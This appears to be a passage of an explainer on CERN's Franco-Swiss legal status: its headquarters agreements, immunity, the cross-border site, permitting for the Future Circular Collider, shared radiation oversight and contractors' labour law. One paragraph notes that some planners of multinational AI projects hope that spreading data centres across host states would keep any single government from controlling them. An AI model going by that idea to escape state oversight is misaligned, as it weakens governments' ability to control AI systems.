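# CERN's Franco-Swiss site and international organizations with several host states

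## What does it mean for an organization to have several host states?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the edge of Geneva. It has land in both Switzerland and France, and the border crosses its main site, at Meyrin. A *host state* is a country where an international organization has premises. CERN has two, and a set of treaties determines which country's law applies on each part of its land, whose police may enter, and which customs and immigration rules apply to people and equipment passing through. Other bodies, including an airport, a space agency, two research facilities and a uranium company, work in several countries under quite different rules.

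### What an international organization is

In 2011, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, defined an international organization as one that has its own international legal personality and was established by a treaty or another instrument of international law. Legal personality means that the organization can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. A later version, which Paparinskis (2023) presented for the Commission's drafting committee in *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*, also requires at least one organ "capable of expressing a will distinct from that of its members". Some committee members found "will" and "distinct" too vague for a definition, and the phrase stayed as a compromise. Members may include bodies other than states, but private persons and non-governmental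 organizations cannot found an international organization, so a company is not one, however many countries it works in.

CERN is a fair example of an organization with a will distinct from that of its member states. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in the governing Council, and a simple majority of the states present and voting decides most matters. CERN can therefore do something that a member state voted against. The Director-General and the staff may not take instructions from any government. These rules also apply to France and Switzerland, which get no extra votes for providing the land.

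### Why each host needs its own agreement

An international organization has no territory, so whatever it builds stands on some state's ground, where that state's law and authorities apply by default. This is the rule of *territoriality*. In *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice (PCIJ) stated that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state". The rule is less strict about court cases, and a state may often judge in its own courts things that happened abroad. For example, a Swiss judge can sometimes try a case about events in France, but a Swiss police officer cannot make an arrest there unless France has agreed.

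Territoriality, which a company accepts as a condition of doing business, is more awkward for a laboratory that many governments fund together, because the host government gains power over it that the others lack. Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, then CERN's legal counsel, described the danger in the CERN Bulletin interview *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities*. A host state with no limits on its power could choose which employees get work permits and which may enter the country. It could also tax CERN's income, which consists of the other states' membership contributions, so Swedish or Italian money meant for physics would go to the host's treasury.

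In the CERN Convention, the member states promised to make the exchange of scientists easier, subject to their own laws on entry and residence. Article IX leaves privileges and immunities to separate agreements between CERN and each member state. If a state has one of CERN's laboratories on its territory, the agreement must also regulate the "special relations" between that state and CERN.

A treaty of this kind between an organization and one host state is called a *headquarters agreement*, though the French term for France's treaty with CERN translates as *status agreement*. According to the text of a later CERN protocol on Overheid.nl (2007), the Dutch government's legislation site, CERN concluded its agreement with Switzerland on 11 June 1955 and its agreement with France on 13 September 1965, and the French agreement was revised on 16 June 1972. An organization with several host states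 can still have a single official seat. CERN's has always been in Geneva, and the Council could move it by a two-thirds majority of the member states, but only to a place where CERN has another laboratory.

The agreement also matters because an organization, unlike a foreign state, does not have immunity in a country's courts by virtue of its status. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992), the Swiss Federal Tribunal held that an organization's immunity must rest on an international instrument. A group of firms had taken CERN to arbitration over a construction contract, and the dispute reached the Swiss courts through an attempt to annul the award. Lawyers have not entirely settled whether custom could provide immunity where no treaty does. The International Law Commission's latest draft guidelines, as reported in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations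 are parties* (Fife, 2026), leave that point to the commentary.

Immunity based on a treaty protects an organization only in the states that have accepted the treaty. CERN encountered this limit when it built the Large Hadron Collider, its largest accelerator. More than twenty firms in some ten countries made and assembled the parts for the machine's 1,232 dipole magnets, so components constantly crossed borders on the way to Geneva. The customs privileges granted by France and Switzerland did not prevent tax costs from accumulating in other countries, and according to the CERN Bulletin interview, some CERN employees had to phone the laboratory after officers stopped them at border posts. CERN and its member states then adopted a protocol that gives CERN similar privileges in the other member states. France and Switzerland are not parties to it, because their own agreements with CERN remain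 in force.

### What a host usually grants

The standard list of privileges and immunities appears in the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007). It has ten headings, from inviolable premises to exemption from military duties, and the Federal Council, which is the Swiss government, decides case by case how much of the list an organization gets. The headquarters agreement then sets out the details. CERN's agreement, the Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche Nucléaire* (1955), is much older than the Act but covers most of the same privileges and immunities.

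In Article 1, Switzerland recognises CERN's legal personality, which allows CERN to sign contracts, own property and appear in court proceedings. Without this recognition in some foreign markets, CERN's pension fund, which has no legal status separate from CERN's, had trouble investing there until the later protocol gave CERN the same recognition.

*Immunity from jurisdiction* means that national courts may not judge the organization. Under Article 6, nobody can bring CERN before a Swiss court unless the Council, or a person it has authorised, has expressly waived the immunity. The same article protects CERN's property from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. Staff have immunity only for what they do, say or write in their official functions. A CERN engineer would be immune for approving a bad design at work, but not for a quarrel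 with a neighbour. The Director-General must waive a staff member's immunity when it obstructs justice and CERN does not need it.

The extent of an organization's immunity depends on negotiation. The European Space Agency's *Convention-Annex I* allows people to sue the agency over accidents involving its motor vehicles. CERN's agreement with Switzerland has no such exception.

Because immunity can keep people with valid claims, such as a supplier with an unpaid invoice, from suing in court, CERN undertook in Article 24 to provide other ways of settling disputes. Its staff can take complaints to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Independent experts appointed by the parties decide disputes with contractors. Under the draft guidelines that Fife presented in May 2026, states are likewise to respect immunity, and organizations in return "shall make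 provision for appropriate modes of dispute settlement".

*Inviolability* means that no Swiss official may enter CERN's land or buildings without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorised representative, and that the archives are also off limits. The Swiss part of the site remains Swiss territory, and Swiss law applies there, subject to the exceptions in the treaties, but the Swiss authorities may not enter to enforce it without that consent.

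CERN's movable property and the buildings it owns and uses are exempt from federal, cantonal and communal taxes. CERN still pays charges for public services. Switzerland agreed to help three groups enter, stay in and leave the country: delegates of the member states, CERN's staff, and anyone else CERN invites, whatever their nationality. Ordinary immigration restrictions do not apply to them. For delegates, this holds regardless of Switzerland's relations with the government that sent them.

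In Article 26 of the Swiss Federal Council's 1955 agreement with CERN, Switzerland reserved the right to take any precautions its security requires. It also promised to contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that the two can agree on how to protect CERN's interests. Either side may ask to revise the agreement, and if the talks fail, either may end it on two years' notice. CERN's protection is therefore reliable from day to day but not permanent, because it depends on the government continuing to want the organization there.

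Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's Act, an applicant can have such an agreement only if its aims are non-profit and useful internationally, its work belongs to the sphere of international relations, and its presence is of special interest to Switzerland. Private non-governmental organizations and for-profit businesses are not eligible.

### When the border runs through the organization

An organization with a second host state has a second agreement, with its own exceptions and notice period, and a second government that can ask to change it. Any organization with premises in two countries has this problem, however far apart the premises are. Member states can reduce it by agreeing on a common list of privileges in advance. The Swiss foreign ministry's guide *Immunity of International Organisations* (2026) lists three places where the rules may be set out, namely the organization's statutes,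 a protocol among its members, and the headquarters agreement. ESA's member states put a common list in an annex to its founding convention, and the agency adds agreements with individual hosts where it needs them. One example is the 1999 seat agreement for its technical centre at Noordwijk, cited in a later exchange in the Dutch treaty series, the *Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden*.

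At CERN, unlike at Noordwijk, people can enter another country by walking to the next building. According to CERN's anniversary website, the extension of 1965 made the laboratory the only research centre in the world to straddle the border of two countries. In the preamble to their treaty on the extension, the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), the two governments noted that a border between two sovereignties crosses the site and that this may give rise to "particular situations". They then made territoriality the basic rule on each side.

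Under strict territoriality, an electrician whose employer has a maintenance contract with CERN is subject to Swiss labour law in one building and French labour law in the next, and may switch between them several times a day. The two countries have different rules on pay, working time and leave. The Swiss Federal Council's *Message portant approbation des accords conclus avec la France et le CERN* (2012), a dispatch to parliament, describes this situation and the years of protests and strikes that regularly paralysed CERN's work. It also quotes the cantonal government of Geneva, which supervises the local labour market and in 2010 called the regime unmanageable and almost impossible to check.

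The police face a similar problem. If someone steals equipment on the Swiss side and carries it a few hundred metres into France, the theft falls under Swiss law, but under the *Lotus* rule a Swiss officer has to stop at the border unless France has agreed otherwise. The equipment has also moved from one customs territory to another, even though it is still inside the laboratory.

Headquarters agreements do little about these problems, because each one regulates relations between CERN and a single state. The electrician's employer is an ordinary firm under ordinary law and, as the Swiss Federal Council points out in its dispatch, gets no benefit from CERN's privileges. The police officer's difficulty is with France, and CERN has no power to resolve it. Such cases need an agreement between the two hosts about each other's law and officials. The need is pressing when people work in both countries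 during the same day. An organization with one host has no need for such an agreement, and one with two hosts far apart has little need, since people and goods move between its sites as they would across any other border.

### Five ways to spread over several countries

States have built shared facilities across a border, entirely in one country, or with parts in several countries. The SKA Observatory, a radio astronomy organization, and the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility, both have parts in several countries. Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, differs from these because it consists of commercial companies, and governments control it under a treaty.

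| Arrangement | Example | What is where |
|---|---|---|
| One site across a border | CERN | A laboratory on Swiss and French land |
| A jointly run facility wholly on one state's soil | Basel-Mulhouse airport | In France, under joint French and Swiss management |
| Separate centres under separate agreements | European Space Agency | Headquarters in Paris, a technical centre in the Netherlands, further centres elsewhere |
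| One facility split between countries | SKA Observatory; European Spallation Source | Telescopes in Australia and South Africa, headquarters in Britain; a neutron source in Sweden, a data centre in Denmark |
| Ordinary companies supervised under a treaty | Urenco | Enrichment plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States |

People who plan multinational AI projects look at these cases because they have to decide where to put the hardware. AI models are trained and run on specialised chips in data centres, and the state where a data centre stands can cut the power or seize the machines. Some planners take CERN as their model, and some hope that spreading data centres across several host states would prevent any single government from controlling the project.

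## How did CERN spread from Geneva into France, above and below ground?

CERN started entirely in Switzerland. Its 1953 founding convention put the seat in Geneva, and the laboratory built its first two accelerators at Meyrin, on land that ended at the French border. Every larger machine since has needed ground in France.

### The extension of 1965

In the 1960s a committee of European physicists proposed the Intersecting Storage Rings, two rings in which proton beams would circulate and collide. Monteil (1966) explained the plan to the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*. The collisions would match those of a conventional accelerator of 1,700 billion electronvolts, about sixty times the energy of CERN's proton synchrotron. The rings had to stand beside that synchrotron because it supplied their protons, but CERN's Swiss land ended at the French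 border.

France acquired 40 hectares next to the Meyrin land and leased them to CERN. On 13 September 1965 the parties signed two treaties alongside the lease. The status agreement between France and CERN gave the organization much the same privileges on French soil as it had in Switzerland. The Franco-Swiss convention kept each country's law in force on its own side, with a few exceptions. Either party can end the French agreement on two years' notice, as with CERN's agreement with Switzerland, so CERN has since depended on the continued consent of both governments.

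The convention also forbids CERN to build anything above ground along the border unless both governments expressly agree. The draft *Plan sectoriel CERN* (2025), from the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SEFRI), gives the required clearance as 10 metres on the French side and 2 metres on the Swiss. The ban does not cover tunnels, and CERN's later machines cross the border underground.

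### Prévessin and the 27-kilometre tunnel

In February 1971 the CERN Council approved the 300 GeV programme, named after the planned energy of a new accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron. The member states had first amended the founding convention so that CERN could run more than one laboratory. The new ring was almost 7 kilometres in circumference and was the first CERN accelerator to pass beneath the border. CERN built the accelerator's main surface buildings on a large new site at Prévessin-Moëns, in France.

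The Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP) came next, in a circular tunnel 27 kilometres long. Most of the tunnel lies under the Pays de Gex, the part of France next to Geneva, and the rest under Switzerland. LEP ran from 1989 to 2000. CERN then removed it and installed the Large Hadron Collider in the same tunnel, where it started up in September 2008.

This growth left CERN with far more land in France than in Switzerland. Another French Senate report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (Saury, 2018), lists 516.63 hectares in ten French communes and 108 hectares in three Swiss ones. More than half of the French land is in Prévessin-Moëns. SEFRI's draft plan gives separate figures for the two main fenced sites, as of September 2024.

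| Land | In France | In Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Whole CERN site (2018) | 516.63 ha | 108.00 ha |
| Fenced part of it (2018) | 168.03 ha | 49.36 ha |
| Meyrin site (2024) | 39 ha | 39 ha |
| Prévessin site (2024) | 87 ha | none |

According to Saury, 49.2% of the Meyrin site is in France. Most of CERN's researchers and nearly all of its administration work at the site. According to SEFRI, 254 of the site's 400 buildings are on the Swiss part. France's share of the land is therefore larger than its share of CERN's daily work.

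### Digging under other people's land

A long tunnel passes beneath hundreds of plots that CERN neither owns nor leases, and France and Switzerland have different rules on who owns the ground that far down. Article 552 of the French Civil Code gives the owner of a plot the ground beneath it, with no fixed depth limit. Under Article 667 of the Swiss Civil Code, ownership extends only as far down as the owner has an interest in using the ground. That interest covers a cellar or a well but normally not a tunnel 200 metres down, where the canton controls the ground.

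In France, a tunnel builder needs each landowner to agree to a sale or an easement, which is a right to use part of someone else's land for a set purpose. If an owner refuses, the state can expropriate, but only after the authorities hold a public inquiry and declare the project to be of public utility.

On the surface, too, CERN builds largely on land that belongs to others. In Switzerland it holds *surface rights*, which let it put up and own buildings on someone else's land. The canton of Geneva granted such rights in 1959 and 1969, and the federal government did so in 1974, under a contract that the two sides replaced in 1998. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message concernant la modification de la loi fédérale sur l'encouragement* (2024), the federal grants cover 71 hectares. CERN cannot at present build on 60 of them, mostly because they are zoned for farming or forest, so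 it depends on the planning authority even where it already holds surface rights.

### The dispute over the LEP tunnel

In 1983 CERN hired five construction companies, which worked together as the Groupement Fougerolle, to dig the LEP tunnel. Under their contract, any dispute would go to arbitrators appointed by the parties for that case. The companies began arbitration in 1986 and claimed an extra 430 million Swiss francs. In December 1991 the arbitrators awarded them 45 million for the cost of speeding up the work. The companies then asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal to annul the award.

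A year later the Swiss Federal Tribunal held their appeal inadmissible because CERN had immunity under its headquarters agreement. Courts in many countries give foreign states immunity for acts of government but not for commercial dealings, such as building contracts. The tribunal held that this distinction does not apply to international organizations, so CERN's immunity was absolute. It also held that CERN's agreement to arbitrate did not give the Swiss courts any power to review the result.

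The companies were left with about a tenth of what they had claimed. A firm that digs for CERN has to rely on the arbitration clause in its contract, because a Swiss court will not correct the arbitrators' decision. Immunity was valuable to CERN in this dispute over the price of a tunnel that both host states had already allowed, but it is much less help to an organization that needs permission for a new tunnel.

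### The Future Circular Collider

CERN now wants to build a tunnel more than three times as long for the Future Circular Collider (FCC). The 91-kilometre ring would lie at an average depth of 200 metres beneath the French departments of Haute-Savoie and Ain and the canton of Geneva, according to CERN's *The public consultation process for the Future Circular Collider (FCC) project begins* (2026). The depth would vary between 100 and 400 metres, as Terra (2026) reported in *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN*, and the route would pass under Lake Geneva and almost reach Annecy. Eight surface sites would give access to the tunnel, five of them in Haute-Savoie.

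The first machine in the tunnel, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons to study the Higgs boson and other particles. It would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, slightly more than a third of it for excavation, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026). CERN's own budget falls several billion short of the total cost.

On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council adopted a new European strategy for particle physics, with the FCC-ee as the preferred next flagship project. The Council intends to decide by 2028 whether to build it, taking into account the results of public consultations in both host states (CERN, 2026). The Swiss consultation opened on 18 May 2026 and the French one on 2 June, and both closed at the start of October. If the Council approves the project, construction would begin in the early 2030s.

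### How Switzerland moved the decision from Geneva to Bern

Under the existing rules, everything CERN builds in Switzerland needs a permit from the canton of Geneva. For the most complex projects, this takes about eight years and three steps: a cantonal structure plan, a land-use plan and a building permit. The canton asked the federal government to take over, and on 27 September 2024 the Swiss Parliament amended the federal act on research and innovation to allow this.

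The amendment gives the federal government sole power to approve CERN projects that extend the built-up area or have strategic importance. The FCC would do both. The canton keeps the smaller works, such as renovations and modest extensions. According to the Swiss Federal Council, the new route has two steps:

- **The sectoral plan.** This is a federal land-use plan for CERN's buildings in Switzerland, and it binds federal, cantonal and communal authorities. A project with considerable effects on land and the environment must normally appear in it before anyone can approve the construction plans. The FCC would need a supplementary document of its own.
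- **Plan approval.** A single federal decision replaces all the other permits. Neither the canton nor a commune has to agree, and the federal authority follows cantonal law only as far as that law does not block the project or restrict it disproportionately. If CERN cannot buy the land or rights it needs, expropriation is possible.

SEFRI's *Ordonnance concernant la procédure d'approbation des plans des constructions et installations* (2025) explains a draft ordinance that would set out the procedure for approving CERN's building plans. CERN would have to list the plots and easements it needs and document its attempts to negotiate with the owners. The public could inspect the plans for 30 days and object to them. SEFRI would then approve or reject the application, and opponents could appeal to the Federal Administrative Court and then to the Federal Tribunal.

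The new system is not yet in force. SEFRI had planned to start it in 2026, but in a note of 29 June 2026 it expected the amended act and the sectoral plan to take effect in 2027. The cantonal procedure applies until then.

### Objections from Geneva

The transfer has annoyed some people in Geneva. Philippe de Rougemont, a member of the cantonal parliament, cited a December 2020 letter in which the cantonal government asked the federal government to take the lead "afin de diminuer les procédures de recours" (to reduce the number of appeals). He also objected that CERN was organising and paying for the public consultation on its own project, and feared that the FCC would get too far along to stop. Another member, Jeanneret (2026), asked in *Nouveau collisionneur du CERN* whether the arrangement did not create a bias.

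The Conseil d'Etat de Genève, the cantonal government, replied in *Réponse du Conseil d'Etat à la question écrite de Philippe de Rougemont* (2026) that the developer of any project in Geneva runs and pays for the consultation, and that CERN pays for the French debate too. Two independent experts oversee the Swiss process and will publish their own final analysis, so CERN's member states could see if anyone had altered it. This answers the worry about a doctored report fairly well, but it does less to answer the complaint about local power. The cantonal government conceded that the canton has no part in CERN's decisions and cannot oblige CERN to send documents to the member states. The federal government holds the Swiss seat on the CERN Council.

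Other critics oppose the collider itself. Noé21 (2026), a Geneva campaign group, recommends dropping the project. It argues that the tunnel is sized for a second, more powerful machine that still needs 20 to 30 years of research, and that part of the investment will have been wasted if CERN never builds that machine.

Opponents have few ways to challenge the new Swiss law. Nobody demanded a referendum on it before the deadline. A popular initiative to change the federal constitution is still possible, but it needs 100,000 signatures and then a majority of both voters and cantons, so Geneva could not pass it alone. Swissinfo's *Geneva campaigners demand local say on Future Circular Collider* (2026) reported in October that campaigners were still demanding a local say after the consultation closed. Opponents will be able to file individual objections and court appeals once CERN submits construction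 plans.

### The French procedure

In France the process began with a public debate under the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), the state body for consultations on large projects. CERN and RTE, which runs the French electricity grid, jointly referred the project to the commission because the collider would need a new grid connection (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, *Projet FCC du CERN*, 2026). The commission decided on 5 November 2025 to hold a debate (CNDP, *Futur collisionneur circulaire et son raccordement électrique en Haute Savoie*). More than 2,400 people took part in the meetings. The commission scheduled its conclusions for 3 December 2026, and CERN has to respond to them.

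Even after the debate, CERN would still need French permits and, wherever owners refused to sell, a declaration of public utility. Local politicians have used the debate to press for concessions. In September 2026, eighty elected officials from both countries demanded more transparency because they feared the environmental effects, according to Terra's *Haute Savoie : 80 élus exigent plus de transparence sur le méga-collisionneur* (2026). WRS reported in *New CERN collider still under consideration* that French communes near Geneva set out conditions later that month and warned that they would not give their approval without guarantees.

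### Why either host can stop the ring

France and Switzerland could each block the FCC by refusing permits to build on their territory, although neither has a veto in the CERN Council. According to CERN's *Synthèse du dossier de saisine de la CNDP* (2026), its summary for the French commission, construction cannot start without permits from both countries. A circular accelerator works only as a complete ring, so if either country refused permits for its section, the other's permits would be useless.

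CERN's treaties would probably not let it override a refusal. Inviolability and immunity protect the land and property CERN already has but give it no claim to more. CERN could argue that Switzerland, as host, must ensure the organization's proper functioning on its territory, which SEFRI calls a general principle of international law. But CERN functions today without the FCC, and the new Swiss procedure expressly allows the authority to reject an application.

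A refusal would also cost the host money. Saury cited an estimate that CERN brings the French economy about 500 million euros a year, three to four times what France pays into its budget. CERN would survive, and could build a linear collider or put another machine in the existing 27-kilometre tunnel, although Physics Today describes these options as inferior. A host could therefore stop this project but could not close the laboratory. When a machine needs the territory of both hosts, either government can stop it by refusing.

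## Which country's law applies on CERN's site?

Under Article II of the Swiss Federal Council's 1965 convention with France, each country's law applies on its own part of the CERN site unless a treaty provides otherwise. The convention itself and CERN's agreements with each host state contain many exceptions. To find out which rule governs a matter at CERN, a lawyer has to check the treaties first, then CERN's own rules, and then national law for anything neither covers.

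Suppose a catering firm runs a canteen on the Swiss part of the Meyrin site. It has none of CERN's immunities, so it has to follow Swiss food law, although a Swiss food inspector needs the Director-General's consent to enter. If CERN dismisses one of its own engineers in the same building, CERN's staff rules apply instead of Swiss employment law.

### What each host grants

CERN has much the same privileges in both countries, and most of the differences are in scope and detail.

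| Subject | Switzerland | France |
|---|---|---|
| Where CERN has its special status | The whole country | Only the leased land (1965), then the whole country (1972) |
| What is inviolable | All land and premises (1955), then premises, enclosed land and underground installations (1973) | All land and premises (1965), then premises, enclosed land and underground installations (1972) |
| CERN's power to make internal rules | No express clause | Express clause (1972) |
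| People wanted by the courts | CERN promised in a separate letter not to shelter them (1965) | CERN promised this in the agreement itself (1965) |
| Disputes between CERN and the host | A tribunal of three | Arbitration |

France's agreement with CERN was revised in 1972 because of the Super Proton Synchrotron. Taittinger (1972) explained the revision to the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*. Most of the new project would be on French soil, so CERN had asked for a legal status that applied throughout France. The French government also wanted to avoid awkward differences from the Swiss terms, and the new site had features that the old agreement did not cover.

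In one of the changes, France limited CERN's inviolability to premises, enclosed land and underground installations. The accelerator had come with hundreds of hectares of extra land, much of it unfenced. Switzerland and CERN adopted the same reading of their own agreement a year after the French change, in *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973). On Saury's figures for 2018, about two-thirds of CERN's French land and just over half of its Swiss land lie outside the fences. On the unfenced French land, police need CERN's consent to enter a building or tunnel, but not to cross open ground.

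CERN and France had a long dispute over the tax clauses, which Pintat (2015) described in another Senate report. The 1972 agreement exempts CERN from direct taxes but has no clause on registration duties, which buyers pay when they acquire property. In 1983 the French tax office told CERN that its pension fund would not have to pay these duties, and CERN then made sixteen exempt purchases. The office reversed its position in 1991. When CERN bought two buildings in Paris in 2008, it left 1.2 million euros in duties unpaid.

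The two sides compromised in April 2013. CERN paid the duties on the Paris buildings, and France agreed to offset them with a contribution. France also exempted CERN's future purchases of official premises, a category that excludes buildings for catering, housing or childcare. Because CERN has immunity, a host that disagrees with it about a clause like this cannot simply take it to court.

In Article 28 of their 1955 agreement, the Swiss Federal Council and CERN set up a tribunal for disputes that cannot be settled by talks. Each side appoints one member, and the two members choose a president. If they cannot agree on one, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses. According to Monteil, the original French agreement also provided for arbitration.

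### CERN's own rules, and what it owes the hosts

Under Article II of the French agreement, CERN may issue internal regulations that apply throughout its site and establish the conditions it needs to function. France can grant this power only on its own territory. The Swiss agreement has no such clause, so in Switzerland CERN relies on its general status as an international organization. In slides on its governance, CERN (2017) attributes the power to that status and lists staff, financial, procurement, and safety rules as examples.

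Gröniger-Voss (2007), in *CERN An Intergovernmental Organization*, justified separate employment rules on the practical ground that CERN has to recruit the best people from all its member states. She also said that national safety procedures do not apply directly, but that CERN respects the host states' standards in practice. Her colleague Roy (2007), who worked on accelerator safety, went further and told an audience in the same month that national laws are "not applicable" to CERN. That is too broad, because a private firm working on the site cannot ignore national law just because its customer is CERN.

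CERN owes the hosts several things in return. In the 1955 agreement it undertook to help the Swiss authorities administer justice and enforce police regulations, to prevent abuse of its privileges, and to avoid harming Swiss security. It accepted a longer list in an exchange of letters with Switzerland on 13 September 1965, the day France and Switzerland signed their convention:

- CERN has to insure itself against civil liability.
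- For radiation and waste water, it has to respect the safety standards in international and national regulations, or those that match the state of knowledge.
- It has to fence the Swiss part of its site, except on the side that adjoins the French part, and leave a two-metre path outside the fence for Swiss customs patrols.
- If it wants to transfer its French lease or buildings to someone else, it needs Switzerland's agreement, which Switzerland may refuse only for an important reason.

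The last of these gives Switzerland a say over who occupies land in France. This is understandable, since no fence separates the French and Swiss parts of the Meyrin site and a new occupant of one part would be inside the same perimeter as the other.

### How the 1965 convention divides authority

Article II determines which state's law applies. Under Article III, the authorities of each state may act only on their own side of the border, apart from exceptions in two annexes. The French government's explanatory notes in the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord sous forme d’échange de lettres* (2018) describe police action as the main exception. The others cover emergency services and the working conditions of contractors' employees. Officials who cross the border under an exception must still respect CERN's privileges.

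The exceptions apply to only part of CERN's land. When CERN expanded in the 1970s, France and Switzerland agreed in *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973* (1973) that the convention would cover the enlarged site, but that Article III and the annexes would apply only to the original site, which spans the border. The Prévessin site was added later and lies wholly in France, so Swiss police have no more power there than elsewhere in France.

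Under Article V, each state keeps the right to take whatever measures it judges necessary for its own security. The two governments may consult each other and CERN about these measures "according to the circumstances", but they do not have to. The agreement between Switzerland and CERN is a little stricter, because the Swiss government promised to contact CERN as soon as it could. In either case, a host that invokes security decides for itself what is necessary, which is probably the biggest gap in CERN's protection.

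In Article IV of the convention, France and Switzerland take the position that neither is internationally responsible for what CERN or its staff do in their official work. Each host's own agreement with CERN has a clause to the same effect. A third country that suffered damage from an accident at CERN might not accept this, since it has not signed the convention, although a member state could put pressure on CERN through the Council. The two hosts also promised to work together if the public interest required them both to intervene.

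Some of the convention covers the physical border. CERN must not disturb the boundary markers. If one moves or breaks, CERN must tell both governments and pay for the repair, and officials from both countries check the result. Article VIII allows exceptions to the ban on building along the border only for structures that CERN considers indispensable. Under the 1973 letters, a new route between the two countries on land later added to CERN's site needs the prior agreement of both, but scientific installations and technical tunnels below the surface do not.

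France and Switzerland must negotiate any dispute about their convention. If negotiation fails, their 1925 treaty on conciliation and compulsory arbitration applies. If CERN were dissolved, Switzerland would handle the liquidation under CERN's founding convention. In Article IX of the Franco-Swiss convention, Switzerland promised that its liquidators would respect France's special rights over the French land.

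Under Article XIII, the convention lasts only as long as both host agreements are in force. It has no notice period of its own and ends on the same day as either agreement. Either host can therefore end its treaty with the other by ending its agreement with CERN. CERN could also end the convention this way, since it is a party to both agreements.

If Switzerland gave notice, the rules on what French and Swiss officials may do on each other's side of the site would end, as would the rule that lets a contractor follow one country's working conditions on both sides. CERN's status agreement with France would remain in force. Territoriality would also still apply, because it needs no treaty, so the strict version of it that has caused CERN so much trouble would probably return.

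### Radiation safety, where one machine had two sets of rules

A particle beam in the Large Hadron Collider passes through both France and Switzerland on every lap. The beam produces radiation and makes equipment radioactive, but until 2011 different safety rules applied to the French and Swiss parts of the same machine.

CERN had two conventions with France, one from 1972 on radiation protection and one from 2000 on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider and the Super Proton Synchrotron. It also had a 1993 agreement with Switzerland on radiation protection. CERN (2010) asked its Council to replace all three, arguing that the facilities form "a single entity from the technical viewpoint" and so need a single set of rules.

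Roy described how the French system worked for the Large Hadron Collider. CERN wrote an 832-page safety report, 135 pages of operating rules, a waste study and an emergency plan. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, passed these to a technical institute, the IRSN, which questioned CERN for more than two years before the two met to argue over its findings. The institute made no formal recommendations in the end, which had never happened before. The Swiss authorities followed the process closely, but CERN and the French only kept them informed. CERN, the French and the Swiss also had a committee for informal discussions.

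CERN worried about what this procedure implied, because it was not legally a "basic nuclear installation", the French category for nuclear facilities that need a state licence, and in principle it dealt with France as an equal. Roy admitted that the wording of the 2000 convention suggested otherwise, and complained that people at CERN still asked too often about the requirements for basic nuclear installations. Roy thought an international organization should never waive its rights by accepting a national licensing scheme. The danger, presumably, was that CERN would become an ordinary licence holder by habit, without anyone deciding that it should.

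CERN, France and Switzerland signed a new agreement on 15 November 2010, and it took effect on 16 September 2011. According to ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), both hosts now supervise CERN on a common legal basis, which covers nuclear safety as well as radiation protection and applies to all present and future installations. The agreement also made the meetings between the three sides official.

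Under the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), CERN has the main responsibility for safety and writes its own rules, which it submits to the French and Swiss authorities for certification. To certify a rule, each authority must confirm in writing that the rule gives guarantees equivalent to those of its own national regulations, taking CERN's operating needs into account. Neither country's regulations apply directly, but because both authorities must agree, CERN's rule will tend to follow the stricter standard where the two countries differ.

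This differs from the arrangement for contractors' employees, where CERN works out which country will have the larger share of the work, and that country's conditions apply on both sides of the border. Picking one country would have been harder to defend for radiation, since people on both sides live near the same tunnel.

The two authorities and CERN meet at least twice a year, and any of the three can call a meeting. For a new facility, CERN has to provide an impact study and a preliminary safety file at the design stage, a full safety file before it starts operating, and a final version once it has answered the authorities' questions. Inspectors from the two countries can visit together. They agree the dates and topics with CERN in advance, though they can arrange extra visits if needed. After each visit they send a letter, and CERN has to respond to any requests in it. CERN must also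 report significant incidents to both authorities without delay, and it sends the radiation doses of people who work on its site to both national registers.

The rules on radioactive material show how far the agreement departs from territoriality. CERN needs a permit to import or export such material, and each host state takes account of permits issued by the other. CERN alone decides how to move the material within its site. A technician can take an activated magnet part from the French side of Meyrin to the Swiss side without asking either government, but a lorry carrying the same part by public road to Prévessin has to follow European rules on dangerous goods, with some exemptions. The host states dispose of the waste and must divide it fairly between them by quantity, radioactivity and toxicity.

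The regulators are still the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health and France's ASN, which became ASNR when it merged with the IRSN in 2025. They have less power over CERN than regulators usually have over a nuclear operator, because the agreement contains no fines and CERN has no operating licence for them to withdraw. If a dispute about the agreement persists, it goes to the President of the CERN Council and then to a single arbitrator. Any party can leave the agreement on three years' notice.

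Either host may, however, ask CERN to suspend its machines in the interest of national security. This is formally a request, but the agreement also preserves the security powers that each host reserved in its own agreement with CERN. CERN would find such a request hard to refuse because it depends on both governments for land and building permits.

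## Which labour law covers contractors who work on both sides of the border?

A month before their 2010 radiation agreement, France, Switzerland and CERN signed another about the people who guard, clean, repair and build things at CERN but work for outside firms. About a hundred of these firms worked at CERN permanently, with around a thousand employees, according to the impact study in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord* (2012). In September 2024, CERN (2024) reported about 2,000 contractors' employees and 2,676 staff of its own.

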